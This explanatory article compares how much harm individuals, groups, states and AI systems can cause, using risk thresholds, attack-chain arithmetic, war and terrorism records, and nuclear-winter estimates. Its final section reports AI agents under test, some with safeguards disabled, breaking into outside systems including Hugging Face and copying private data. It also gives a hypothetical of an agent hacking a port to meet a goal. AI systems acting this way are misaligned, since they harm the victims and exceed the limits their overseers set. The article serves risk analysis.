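# How much harm AI systems, individuals and states can each cause, and how many people may become able to cause mass harm

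## What destructive capacity means and how it can be compared

Destructive capacity is the most harm an actor could cause if it tried, given its knowledge, its resources and the defences it faces. The actor may be a person, a small group, a state or, more recently, an artificial intelligence (AI) system. States have far more destructive capacity than the others. Researchers and governments now compare the four because technology may enable small groups to do what once took a state, and because AI systems may add to what people can do or cause harm that nobody asked for. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), advanced AI may by default raise the destructive capacity of both the most powerful and the general population.

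Almost anyone might set off a disaster with enough luck, so a useful measure of destructive capacity has to exclude very unlikely outcomes. Planners who rank national risks do this by using a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes as the worst plausible version of an event after highly unlikely extremes are excluded. By the same standard, a capacity of ten thousand deaths means that a competent attempt could plausibly kill that many people without depending on a freak run of accidents.

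### Capacity, motive and expected harm

Destructive capacity is separate from the wish to use it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to bring about the end of the world, but its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. Other groups hold back for practical reasons. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that terrorists who live among a sympathetic population rely on it for recruits, resources and legitimacy, which indiscriminate killing would put at risk.

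Official risk assessments also separate capability from intent. To estimate how likely an attack is, the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) assesses the intent and capability of malicious actors and the vulnerability of their targets. Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection is more cautious. Its *National risk analysis methodology* (2026) gives a likelihood for earthquakes and power shortages but only a "plausibility" for deliberate attacks.

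Expected harm combines all of these by multiplying the harm from a successful attack by the chance that the actor attempts one and by the chance that the attempt succeeds. The figures below are invented only to show how the ranking can reverse.

| Actor | Deaths if the attack succeeds | Chance of an attempt in a year | Chance of success | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 10,000,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 2 | 100 |
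| Small group | 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 | 200 |
| Individual | 20 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 5 |

The state has a thousand times the small group's capacity but half its expected harm. If the state's chance of an attempt were 1 in 20,000, however, its expected toll would be 250, the highest in the table, and no historical record is long enough to distinguish that probability from the one assumed here. The average also doesn't show that only the state can cause ten million deaths.

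Groups with more capacity to cause harm may be less likely to intend it. Large groups have more resources, so they reach new capabilities first. Most people do not want to hurt others, and the groups that do tend to be small. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes this argument about new technology in general. It applies less well to war, in which large populations do set out to harm one another.

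### Deaths, money and time

Deaths are the usual measure of harm, and they work well for a bomb or an epidemic. A cyber attack mostly costs money and interrupts services, so analysts also need to measure financial loss and how long the disruption lasts. These three measures are difficult to put on one scale.

Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection officially converts each death into a loss of 7.4 million Swiss francs. Of this, 5 million is for the individual and 2.4 million is for lost labour and consumer spending. The office raised the total from 6.2 million in its latest revision. The figure is based on research into what people would pay to reduce accident and health risks, so applying it to the destruction of a city is doubtful.

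Thresholds that AI developers have published imply quite different rates. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, which implies $20 million per death. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an older and more demanding policy, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, which implies nearer $100 million per victim. OpenAI presents these as alternative triggers, not as prices. The financial equivalent of a thousand deaths therefore ranges from about 7 billion francs to about $100 billion, depending on the source.

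In July 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights, made hospitals cancel operations and stopped banks from processing payments. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, put the damage at over $5 billion. Converting that damage into deaths gives several hundred at the Swiss rate and about fifty at the rate implied by the Preparedness Framework, but neither number describes what happened.

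Harm also depends on how long an outage lasts, because some people who would survive a short one die in a long one. The UK's 2026 National Risk Register includes a cyber attack on water infrastructure from which recovery could take several months. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the attack's impact is rated "moderate", which it describes as up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. The Record reported that, in an earlier edition, officials rated cyber attacks on infrastructure as moderate when taken together, but rated a total failure of the electricity grid, which such an attack might cause, as catastrophic. The harm depends more on how far the failure spreads and how fast engineers can reverse it than on the break-in itself.

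The rule for combining scores also affects which events rank as worst. In an older edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, officials averaged five scores, so an event that scored 5 for social disruption and 1 for everything else came out at 1.8. In 2026 the rating is based on the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, so the same event would rank near the top. Two analysts who agree on every fact can therefore disagree about which attack is worse, and it is safer to report deaths, money and duration separately than to combine them.

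### Thresholds

In this comparison, mass harm begins at a thousand deaths or comparable damage. The upper end is the devastation of civilization, which Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* defines as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in global GDP that lasts over a decade. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic if it affects about 10% of humanity. They count everyone affected, including those who survive, so their threshold is much further below Bostrom's than the percentages suggest.

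| Threshold | Approximate scale |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's legal threshold | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion, in one incident |
| Mass harm | 1,000 deaths or comparable damage |
| "Severe harm" for OpenAI | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| A million deaths | A thousand times the mass-harm threshold |
| Catastrophic risk for Grey and Segerie | 10% of humanity affected, over 800 million people |
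| Devastation of civilization for Bostrom | 15% of humanity dead, about 1.2 billion people, or the economic equivalent |

Devastation is more than a million times larger than mass harm. Evidence that a group could kill a thousand people is therefore very weak evidence that it could threaten civilization, but people in this field often infer the second from the first.

### Kinds of actor

An analyst can learn little about an actor from headcount alone. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes six attributes for describing actors: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Part of the idea comes from the research organization RAND, which sorts cyber attackers into five tiers. The second tier includes a single person proficient in information security who has a few weeks and up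 to $10,000. The fifth consists of top-priority operations by the world's most capable institutions.

Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that few described a potential attacker in detail. Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with malicious aims, three months and $1 million of computing power. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced". The missing detail matters for any claim about "individuals", because the term covers both Magic's undergraduate and a person with a laptop and a free weekend.

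An AI system can enter the comparison as a tool or as an actor. As a tool, it adds to what a person can do, and the harm is attributed to the person who directed it. As an actor, it causes harm that no human directed, which is called autonomous AI harm. OpenAI makes much the same distinction between what a system might help someone do and what it might do on its own. Its definition of loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

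Whether harm counts as misuse or as autonomous AI harm depends on whether a person directed or knowingly allowed it, not on how much of the work the AI system did. If a person orders an AI system to disable a hospital network and the system carries out every step unaided, the system is still a tool, and the harm is misuse. Suppose instead that a freight company asks an AI system to shorten its delivery times, and the system breaks into a port's scheduling software to move the company's ships to the front, which halts the port for a week. The company set a harmless goal, and the system chose how to pursue it. Since nobody directed the harm, it counts as autonomous AI harm, even though causing harm was not the system's goal. If a manager had seen the plan and let it run, the harm would count as misuse.

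The phrase "if it tried" can apply to a machine without wishes if agency is defined by behaviour alone. Under Grey and Segerie's definition, a system has agency when it steadily steers events towards a target despite obstacles, as a chess program steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays. One can then measure what an AI system is able to bring about without considering its inner life. The same measurement applies whether the system is used as a tool or acts on its own, because a system that can break into the port on its own initiative can also do it on command.

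### The attack chain

An attack chain is the sequence of steps between intending harm and causing it, and every step must succeed. An actor is capable if it can complete all the steps of an attack that causes mass harm. An actor that can complete only four out of five steps can't cause that harm.

Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, applies the idea to biological attacks, with five steps that run from the first plan to delivery; chains of this kind go back to a risk chain model by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson. If *p*₁ is the chance of completing the first step, *p*₂ the chance of completing the second once the first is done, and so on, then the chance of completing the whole chain is

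*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅.

Suppose an attack requires five steps, four with a 90% chance of success each and a fifth with a 5% chance. The whole attack then succeeds about 3% of the time. Help that makes the four easy steps certain raises this only to 5%, while help that brings the hard step to 50% raises it to 33%. How much a technology increases the chance of a successful attack therefore depends on which steps it makes easier.

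Small gains at each step also compound quickly. Walsh took data from an OpenAI experiment in which 100 people wrote answers to five planning tasks, half with a chatbot and the internet and half with the internet alone. He treated the experts' accuracy scores as chances of success, multiplied them across the five tasks in 10,000 simulated runs, and assumed that a completed attack would kill 100,000 people. Expected deaths were 500 without the chatbot and 1,700 with it. Those totals correspond to an average chance of success per step of about 35% without the chatbot and 44% with it, so a gain of nine percentage points at each step more than tripled expected deaths.

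The calculation's arithmetic is useful, but its death figures should be disregarded. A good written answer is a poor indicator of success in a laboratory, and the chatbot dates from 2024 or before. Walsh himself reports that the OpenAI team found no statistically significant difference between its two groups. He adds that a more severe disease may provoke a stronger public health response and end up doing less damage.

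Because the links in a chain multiply, a defender can stop an attack along that chain by breaking any one of them. Cybersecurity specialists often reason this way, and the defence company Lockheed Martin divides an intrusion into seven stages so that defenders can interrupt any of them. Zhang also repeats the familiar complaint that an attacker needs only one success while the defender must guard everything. That is true too, because an attacker can choose among many chains and the defender has to break every one of them somewhere.

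### Owned and borrowed capacity

Grey and Segerie illustrate the growth of individual power with a series of "harm radii". In the Stone Age, a person with a rock might harm 5 people, and a few hundred years ago a person with a bomb might harm 100. In 1945, one person with a nuclear weapon could harm 250,000. A nuclear winter today, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, would harm almost 5 billion. The series ends with one person misusing a future AI and harming everyone. They cite only a 2023 public debate as a source for the series, and they state that the last entry is an assumption.

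Under the definition of destructive capacity, the series wrongly attributes to an individual everything after its second entry. A person can pick up a rock, and perhaps build a bomb, alone, but nobody in 1945 could have made a nuclear weapon that way. It took the Manhattan Project, a US government effort, to build the atomic bomb and the air force to drop it. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom notes that only nine states have such weapons and that no non-state actor is believed ever to have had one. Nuclear winter is even further from what one person could cause, since it would follow from a war fought with large arsenals.

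The destructive power of weapons has grown greatly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that the destructive power of the world's explosives rose ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. *The Search for signals of technological activities in the galaxy* (2010) uses a "lethality coefficient", the greatest number of deaths that a weapon can cause in an hour of use, and finds that it grew 60-million-fold in a century. Neither figure measures how many people could obtain these weapons.

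Comparing people's destructive capacity requires separating the capacity a person owns from the capacity a person borrows through a position. Owned capacity is what would remain if every employer, army and government withdrew its cooperation. A head of state with authority over nuclear weapons can order the deaths of millions but owns almost none of that power, because it ends with the term of office and works only while officers obey. An airline pilot is an intermediate case. The skill is the pilot's own, but the airline owns the aircraft and can take the pilot off the roster. Once in the air, though, the pilot may need nobody's consent to kill the few hundred people on board, so most of the protection has to come from selection and medical checks before the flight, or from the second person in the cockpit.

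How safe borrowed capacity is depends on whether machines or people amplify the original action. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) gives an example of each: a launch button that turns the push of a finger into the thrust of a rocket, and a leader whose statement sets followers in motion. Followers, unlike a rocket, can refuse, so the more of the chain that runs through machines, the fewer people are in a position to stop it.

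Access to AI can likewise be borrowed or owned. Someone who uses a model through a company's servers borrows it, because the company can monitor the use and cut it off. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can run and alter, owns it, because, as Zhang stresses, the developer can't monitor how it is used or take it back. A country has one head of state and an airline has a limited number of cockpits, but there is no limit on how many people can have a copy of an open-weight model.

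## What states and small groups of people have been able to destroy

States have caused the highest death tolls in history. The First World War killed roughly 15 to 20 million people and the Second World War roughly 60 to 85 million, including civilians who died of hunger and disease. The deadliest terrorist attack, on 11 September 2001, killed nearly 3,000. The Second World War killed at least twenty thousand times as many people, although it took six years and tens of millions of soldiers.

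Governments have also killed on this scale outside battle. Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, killed or starved 1.5 to 2 million people, about a quarter of the population. Estimates for the famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward range from 15 to 55 million deaths. The government's policies caused the famine but were not intended to starve the country, so historians disagree about how far these deaths should count as killings. The political scientist Rudolph Rummel estimated that governments killed about 170 million people outside battle between 1900 and 1987. Many scholars think his total is too high, and it overlaps with the toll of the Second World War because both include the Holocaust. Even half his total, about 85 million, would match the higher estimates of deaths in that war.

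Little of this destruction required advanced weapons. In Rwanda in 1994, killers armed mostly with machetes, clubs and small arms murdered at least 500,000 people in about a hundred days. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that around 200,000 people took part, or roughly three victims per participant. Many lone gunmen have each killed more than three people. The organisers could cause so many deaths because so many people obeyed them or joined in.

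### Nuclear arsenals and nuclear winter

Nuclear weapons let a state kill as many people with far fewer attackers. On the night of 9 March 1945, nearly 300 American bombers set fire to Tokyo and killed about 100,000 people. In August a single aircraft did comparable damage to Hiroshima. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the only nuclear weapons used in war, killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of that year.

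Nine states held an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. Armed forces had deployed 4,012 of the stockpiled warheads with missiles and aircraft, including 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert. Russia has 5,420 warheads, the United States 5,042, China 620, France 370, the United Kingdom 225, India 190, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 60 (SIPRI, 2026). These estimates are getting harder to make because the last treaty that required Russia and the United States to declare their deployed strategic forces expired in February 2026, and most nuclear states now publish less than they used to.

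Most of the deaths in the worst estimates of nuclear war come from hunger during a nuclear winter. The winter could last for years because heat from the fires and from sunlight on the soot could lift the soot into the stratosphere, where no rain would wash it out. A widely cited set of simulations links models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate the effects. Three of its scenarios appear below. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons.

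| War | Warheads | Soot in the stratosphere | Deaths from the explosions | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| Major powers, including the United States and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

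In the smallest of these wars, calories from crops fall by 7% worldwide. In the largest they fall by about 90% within four years.

The famine figures, including the 2.5 billion deaths in the second row, depend heavily on what the survivors and their governments do. They are for a case in which countries stop trading food but each country shares out what it has to keep as many people alive as possible. In the same simulations, there is enough food for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot under the most generous assumptions (equal distribution across the world, no household waste, and all the crops that people could eat going to people instead of livestock).

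Scientists also dispute how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, simulated the fires from a war with 100 warheads in more detail. It found that most of the soot stayed too low to cool the climate for long. Researchers who expect a nuclear winter replied that the team had chosen an area with too little to burn. Forest fires provide some evidence for their view. Smoke from large fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose into the stratosphere and stayed there for months. But those fires sent up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount for the smallest war in the table.

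The US Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review how nuclear war would affect the environment. The resulting report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), doesn't settle the question. The committee ran no models of its own and left out radioactive fallout. It found that researchers know too little about how much fuel modern cities contain, how fire spreads through rubble, how much soot the fires emit and how high the smoke rises. It concluded that these steps, and the human response at the end, are more uncertain than the rest of the sequence from the war to its effects on people. Errors also accumulate from one step to the next.

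The committee's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half of the 4,400 in the table. The committee also considers a country more likely to use around 50% of its arsenal than all of it. Half of the combined Russian and American stockpiles would be about 4,050 warheads, so 4,400 is high but not absurd. At the same amount of soot per warhead, 2,000 warheads would produce nearly 70 million tonnes, more than the larger war between India and Pakistan would. Even without a nuclear winter, the explosions in a war between major powers could kill more people than both world wars did.

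### What a state's capacity depends on

The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost around $2 billion in 1940s dollars. Even the United States and Russia, the two states with the most experience of building nuclear forces, struggle to replace their missiles. Kristensen and Korda report that the new American land-based missile, the Sentinel, is at least four years late and will cost about 81% more than planned. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late, and most of its test launches have failed. A private group therefore has little prospect of building a nuclear arsenal.

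The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme known, and after 1975 the programme breached a treaty that banned such weapons. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) dates the programme from 1920 to 1992. Estimates of its workforce in the late 1980s range from about 30,000 to more than 60,000 people, depending partly on whether they cover only the nominally civilian institutes or also the military ones.

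Biological weapons have nevertheless killed few people by the standards of war. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 cases between 1915 and 2000 in which states used or may have used them. Japanese attacks on Chinese towns before and during the Second World War caused an average of 330 casualties each, and one led to an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000. The best-known deaths from the Soviet programme came from an accident in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet weapons were never used in a war, so these numbers are a poor guide to what they could have done in one. States also attack one another's computer networks, but so far these attacks have caused more financial loss than death.

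To cause mass destruction, a state needs money, industry and people who follow orders. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged this a false alarm and told his superiors so. Officers can also refuse a leader's orders, but twentieth-century history suggests that most people obey.

### Attacks by small groups and individuals

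Non-state groups are limited to what they can buy, steal or seize. The table lists some of the deadliest attacks of each kind.

| Means | Attack | Attackers | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked aircraft | United States, 11 September 2001 | 19 hijackers | Nearly 3,000 |
| Truck bombs | Sinjar, Iraq, 2007 | A group | About 500 |
| Bomb on an aircraft | Air India Flight 182, 1985 | A small group | 329 |
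| Aircraft crashed by a pilot | EgyptAir Flight 990, 1999 (disputed) | One person | 217 |
| Arson | Daegu underground railway, South Korea, 2003 | One person | 192 |
| Vehicle | Nice, France, 2016 | One person | 86 |
| Firearms | Utøya, Norway, 2011 | One person | 69 |
| Nerve agent | Tokyo underground railway, 1995 | Aum Shinrikyo | 13 |
| Anthrax | Letters in the United States, 2001 | One person, according to the FBI | 5 |

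The men who carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001 were armed with knives. The official US commission on the attacks estimated that the whole plot cost $400,000 to $500,000. The hijackers did not have to make anything destructive, because they crashed airliners full of fuel into occupied towers.

The September 11 hijackers also relied on the custom of cooperating with hijackers, which ended once people learned that these hijackers were crashing the planes on purpose. Passengers on the fourth aircraft heard about the other three by telephone and fought back, and it crashed in a field. Airlines then fitted reinforced cockpit doors, which made it harder for hijackers to get in but also allowed one pilot to lock the other out. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot did this to his captain and flew into a mountain, killing himself and the 149 other people on board.

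One person acting alone has killed at most about 200 people in a single attack, and responsibility for the deaths in two such cases is shared or disputed. In Daegu, mistakes by railway staff allowed the fire to spread to a second train. US investigators attributed the EgyptAir crash to the relief first officer, but Egypt rejected that finding. No individual in the table killed close to a thousand people.

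Islamic State and Hamas, which each had thousands of fighters, were closer to states than to the 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001, because both controlled territory and had something like an army. Islamic State killed more than a thousand captured recruits at Camp Speicher in Iraq in 2014, and the attack that Hamas led on Israel on 7 October 2023 killed about 1,200 people.

The anthrax letters killed five people and infected 17 others who survived. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, had sent them. He killed himself before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the case is weak evidence of what an ordinary person can do, because the state had given the attacker his training, laboratory and access to the bacteria. Millett and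 Snyder-Beattie cite a review of 42 incidents of biological terrorism between 1972 and 2014, in which no other incident caused a death.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the best test of whether money and members can make up for the lack of a state. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, describes its biological weapons programme as the most extensive found outside a government. He draws on *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), for which researchers interviewed former members, some of them on death row. Bleek worked on the early stages of that research, so the two accounts are not independent.

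Aum began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse that only his followers would survive. The cult had about 4,000 members by 1989 and 10,000 in Japan by 1995, with about two dozen properties there and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. In 1990 it spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won almost no votes. After that, Asahara wanted to cause the apocalypse himself.

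The cult spent millions more on weapons. It bought assault rifles and a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union, and land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium. Members travelled to Serbia to search the inventor Nikola Tesla's papers for the design of a machine that could cause earthquakes. Some of the staff had relevant training. The head of the biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and gone on to doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a doctor.

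In 1990 the cult tried to make botulinum toxin. Its members said they produced about 450 tonnes of liquid, and the cult sprayed large amounts from trucks near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill. One member fell into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. In 1993 the cult tried anthrax, first from the roof of one of its buildings in a residential area and then from a truck. Neighbours complained of the smell. Some birds and pets may have died, but no people did. The police took samples but did not test them until after the Tokyo attack two years later.

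The Aum cult most likely never obtained a strain that could harm anyone. Bleek argues that a better strain would not have been enough, because Aum would have had trouble growing it, would probably have infected its own members, and had only crude means of spreading it. When several steps of an attack are each very unlikely to succeed, fixing one of them still leaves the whole attack very unlikely to succeed.

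Aum had more success with chemical weapons. Its first attack with the nerve agent sarin, in March 1994, failed when the equipment malfunctioned and contaminated the attackers (Zanders 2016, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*). Three months later, the cult killed seven people in Matsumoto. On 20 March 1995, its sarin attack on the Tokyo underground killed 13 people.

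Danzig explained the difference between the two programmes by the skills they required. When he presented the study, he said that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, while biology takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The cult's virologist lacked this tacit knowledge of bacteria, which people learn by doing and can hardly pass on in writing.

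Secrecy also held the cult back. It avoided legitimate suppliers of bacteria for fear that the police would trace the purchase. When the police arrested three of its leaders over a land deal in 1990, the cult thought a raid was starting and dismantled its weapons facilities. Only about a dozen of its 10,000 members carried out attacks and other crimes themselves, and many of the others who helped probably did not know what they were working on. In a state weapons programme with 10,000 people, nearly all of them work towards the weapon, and the state's police protect the site.

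Aum's failures offer little reassurance. Bleek attributes them as much to the cult's own bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and a single case this strange is weak evidence about other groups. The cult also kept experimenting for five years despite its failures, and the authorities had many chances to notice.

### How the size of attacks varies

Most terrorist attacks that kill anyone kill only a few people. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, analysed 9,101 deadly attacks since 1968 and found an average of just over four deaths. The attack on New York on 11 September 2001 was the worst, killing 2,749 people. (Their database counts that day's attacks in New York, Washington and Pennsylvania as three events.) If death tolls followed a bell curve, as people's heights do, an attack this far above the average would be practically impossible.

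The death tolls of terrorist attacks have a heavy-tailed distribution, which means that very large attacks are rare but far less rare than they would be under a bell curve. The simplest such distribution is a power law, in which the probability of an attack that kills *x* people is proportional to *x*^(−α). The larger the exponent α, the rarer large attacks are. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) covers 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007, and fits a power law with α = 2.4 ± 0.1 to those that killed at least ten people.

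Under the power law, the chance that an attack kills at least *x* people falls in proportion to *x*^(−1.4), so attacks at least ten times as deadly are about 25 times as rare (10^1.4 ≈ 25). If the law also holds for attacks worse than any so far, 38% of attacks that reach the scale of 11 September would be at least twice as deadly, and 4% would be at least ten times as deadly. The worst attack on record would then be a poor guide to how deadly a future attack could be.

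People had reason to learn this in 2001. Without the New York attack, the deadliest event in Clauset and Woodard's data is the Sinjar bombing, with about 500 deaths. To find out whether an attack more than five times as large was a freak, they removed it from the data, drew 10,000 random samples from the remaining attacks, and fitted a new curve to each sample. On average, the fitted power laws gave each deadly attack a 0.0027% chance of killing at least 2,749 people. Over 13,274 attacks that comes to 0.36 expected events, and the chance of at least one is

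1 − *e*^(−0.36) ≈ 30%.

Other heavy-tailed curves gave probabilities of 11% and 19%, and a more flexible version of the power law gave 35%. An attack on the scale of 11 September was therefore not surprising over four decades, though it was unlikely in any given year.

In *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*, Clauset (2009) reports that the pattern holds separately for different weapons and for rich and poor countries, but not for individual regions or tactics. Nobody has a good explanation for it. In a rejoinder to comments on their paper (2014), Clauset and Woodard called it a puzzle because each attack depends so much on chance.

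Without a known cause, researchers cannot tell where the pattern ends, which is one reason to distrust the curve beyond the data. The shape of the tail is also uncertain. In 2007, Clauset and colleagues rejected one rival to the power law, the log-normal distribution, but five years later Clauset and Woodard could not rule it out. The two curves nearly coincide over the range of attacks that have happened, but the log-normal falls much faster beyond that range. Under the power law, the chance of a terrorist attack with a million deaths in another forty years like those in the data is about 1 in 10,000. Under a log-normal, the chance would be far smaller, and no attack on record is large enough to show which curve is right.

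Estimates of how likely the deadliest attacks are depend heavily on the exponent. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extrapolated to an attack that kills more than five billion people. They used an exponent from earlier work on chemical and biological terrorism, which implies that attacks ten times as deadly are only about three times as rare, and got a chance of 0.0014% per attack. The exponent for terrorism in general gives a chance below one in ten trillion, which is hundreds of millions of times smaller. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their own extrapolation "naive" and use it only for a rough comparison of costs. The data can't support more than that, because they cover few attacks, almost none of which killed many people.

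The way a weapon kills can also limit how many people it kills. A truck bomb can kill only people within reach of the blast, even if the curve extends to higher death tolls. A contagious disease has no such limit, but a curve fitted mostly to bombs, guns and fires can't be used to estimate how often a group will manage to start an epidemic. Extrapolation may therefore overstate the danger from familiar weapons and understate the danger from new ones.

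Clauset and Woodard assumed that every attack is an independent draw from a process that does not change, though they wrote that it would be foolish to believe this in a strong sense, particularly over very long periods. They used the assumption to forecast the decade from 2012 to 2021. If the world continued to have about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, they put the chance of another attack with at least 2,749 deaths at 19% to 46%. The chance was 4% to 12% with 400 attacks a year, and 64% to 94% with 10,000. No single attack in that decade is generally counted as that deadly. With 2,000 attacks a year, this was the likelier outcome on all their curves, so we can't use it to tell which curve is right.

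### Whether terrorists could destroy humanity

Statistics of past attacks can't show whether a group or a person outside government could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilization worldwide. The researchers who have studied this question most directly look at what an attacker would have to do. In *Existential Terrorism* (Cambridge University Press, 2023), Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the likelihood of such a catastrophe is "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term", but that it is theoretically possible.

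Killing everyone through a direct attack would take extraordinary ability. Among existing weapons, Kallenborn and Ackerman consider only biological ones plausibly within reach of a group acting on its own, because a contagious disease spreads without further help from the attacker. Natural barriers and the public health response would still make it very hard to kill everyone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie add that no known disease combines the worst levels of contagiousness, lethality, resistance to treatment and global reach, although each occurs in some disease. They also note that European diseases killed more than 85% of some Native American peoples, who had no immunity to them.

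No group could plausibly obtain enough nuclear weapons to threaten humanity. A group would instead have to provoke states into using theirs, which would depend on political and military leaders reacting exactly as the group needed during a crisis. Even then, nearly all of the destructive capacity would belong to states.

Kallenborn and Ackerman also describe attacks that need much less skill. A saboteur might delay a mission to deflect an asteroid and so cause a catastrophe without directly hurting anyone, but only if a large asteroid were already on its way. Or a terrorist attack with an engineered disease might lead governments to restrict biological research so tightly that they could not cope with a later, worse epidemic. Plans that require less skill generally depend more on circumstances the attacker does not control.

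Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that a handful of the eight billion people alive want to end the world. Another obstacle for them is that such an attack is currently much harder for one person than for several, and any accomplices would have to share the wish.

Kallenborn and Ackerman base their conclusion on argument, give no numerical probability, and call their ranking of the dangers preliminary. They use "extremely low" for the chance that civilization ends, and the phrase would not be accurate for an attack that kills ten thousand people. They also warn that new technology, including AI, may lower the barriers considerably. Other people have been more worried. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford, where the median participant put the chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction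 by 2100 at 2%. That estimate covers states and accidents as well as terrorists, and such a conference attracts people who already expect a catastrophe, so the two assessments are closer than they look.

### The human scale

The table below compares the largest recorded harm with the largest that seems feasible. The estimates in the last column come from simulations, extrapolations and judgements, so they are much less certain than the recorded tolls.

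| Actor | Largest harm on record | Largest harm judged feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | About 200 deaths in one attack | Several hundred deaths with a large aircraft; no reliable estimate for biological weapons |
| Small group | Nearly 3,000 deaths, on 11 September 2001 | Tens of thousands of deaths, if the power law holds beyond the data; the end of civilization is theoretically possible but extremely unlikely, according to Kallenborn and Ackerman |
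| Government, against people under its rule | 15 to 55 million deaths, if the Great Leap Forward famine counts | A large share of the population, as in Cambodia |
| States at war | 60 to 85 million deaths, in the Second World War | About 360 million deaths from nuclear explosions, and more than 5 billion from famine if the high soot estimates are right |

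## What AI systems can do when no human directs the harm

AI systems have already caused harm that nobody directed, though far less than people have caused. During 2026, systems from several AI companies broke into the computers of outside organizations, mostly while the companies were testing the systems. The systems copied private data, and the victims had to investigate and repair the damage. No deaths from these break-ins are known.

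The deaths that people attribute to an AI system's own actions have happened one at a time. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Several families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI over suicides that followed long conversations with their chatbots. Such cases can count as autonomous AI harm, but none approaches mass harm.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Each agent was a copy of a model that could run commands on a computer and work through a long task unaided. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had turned off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability.

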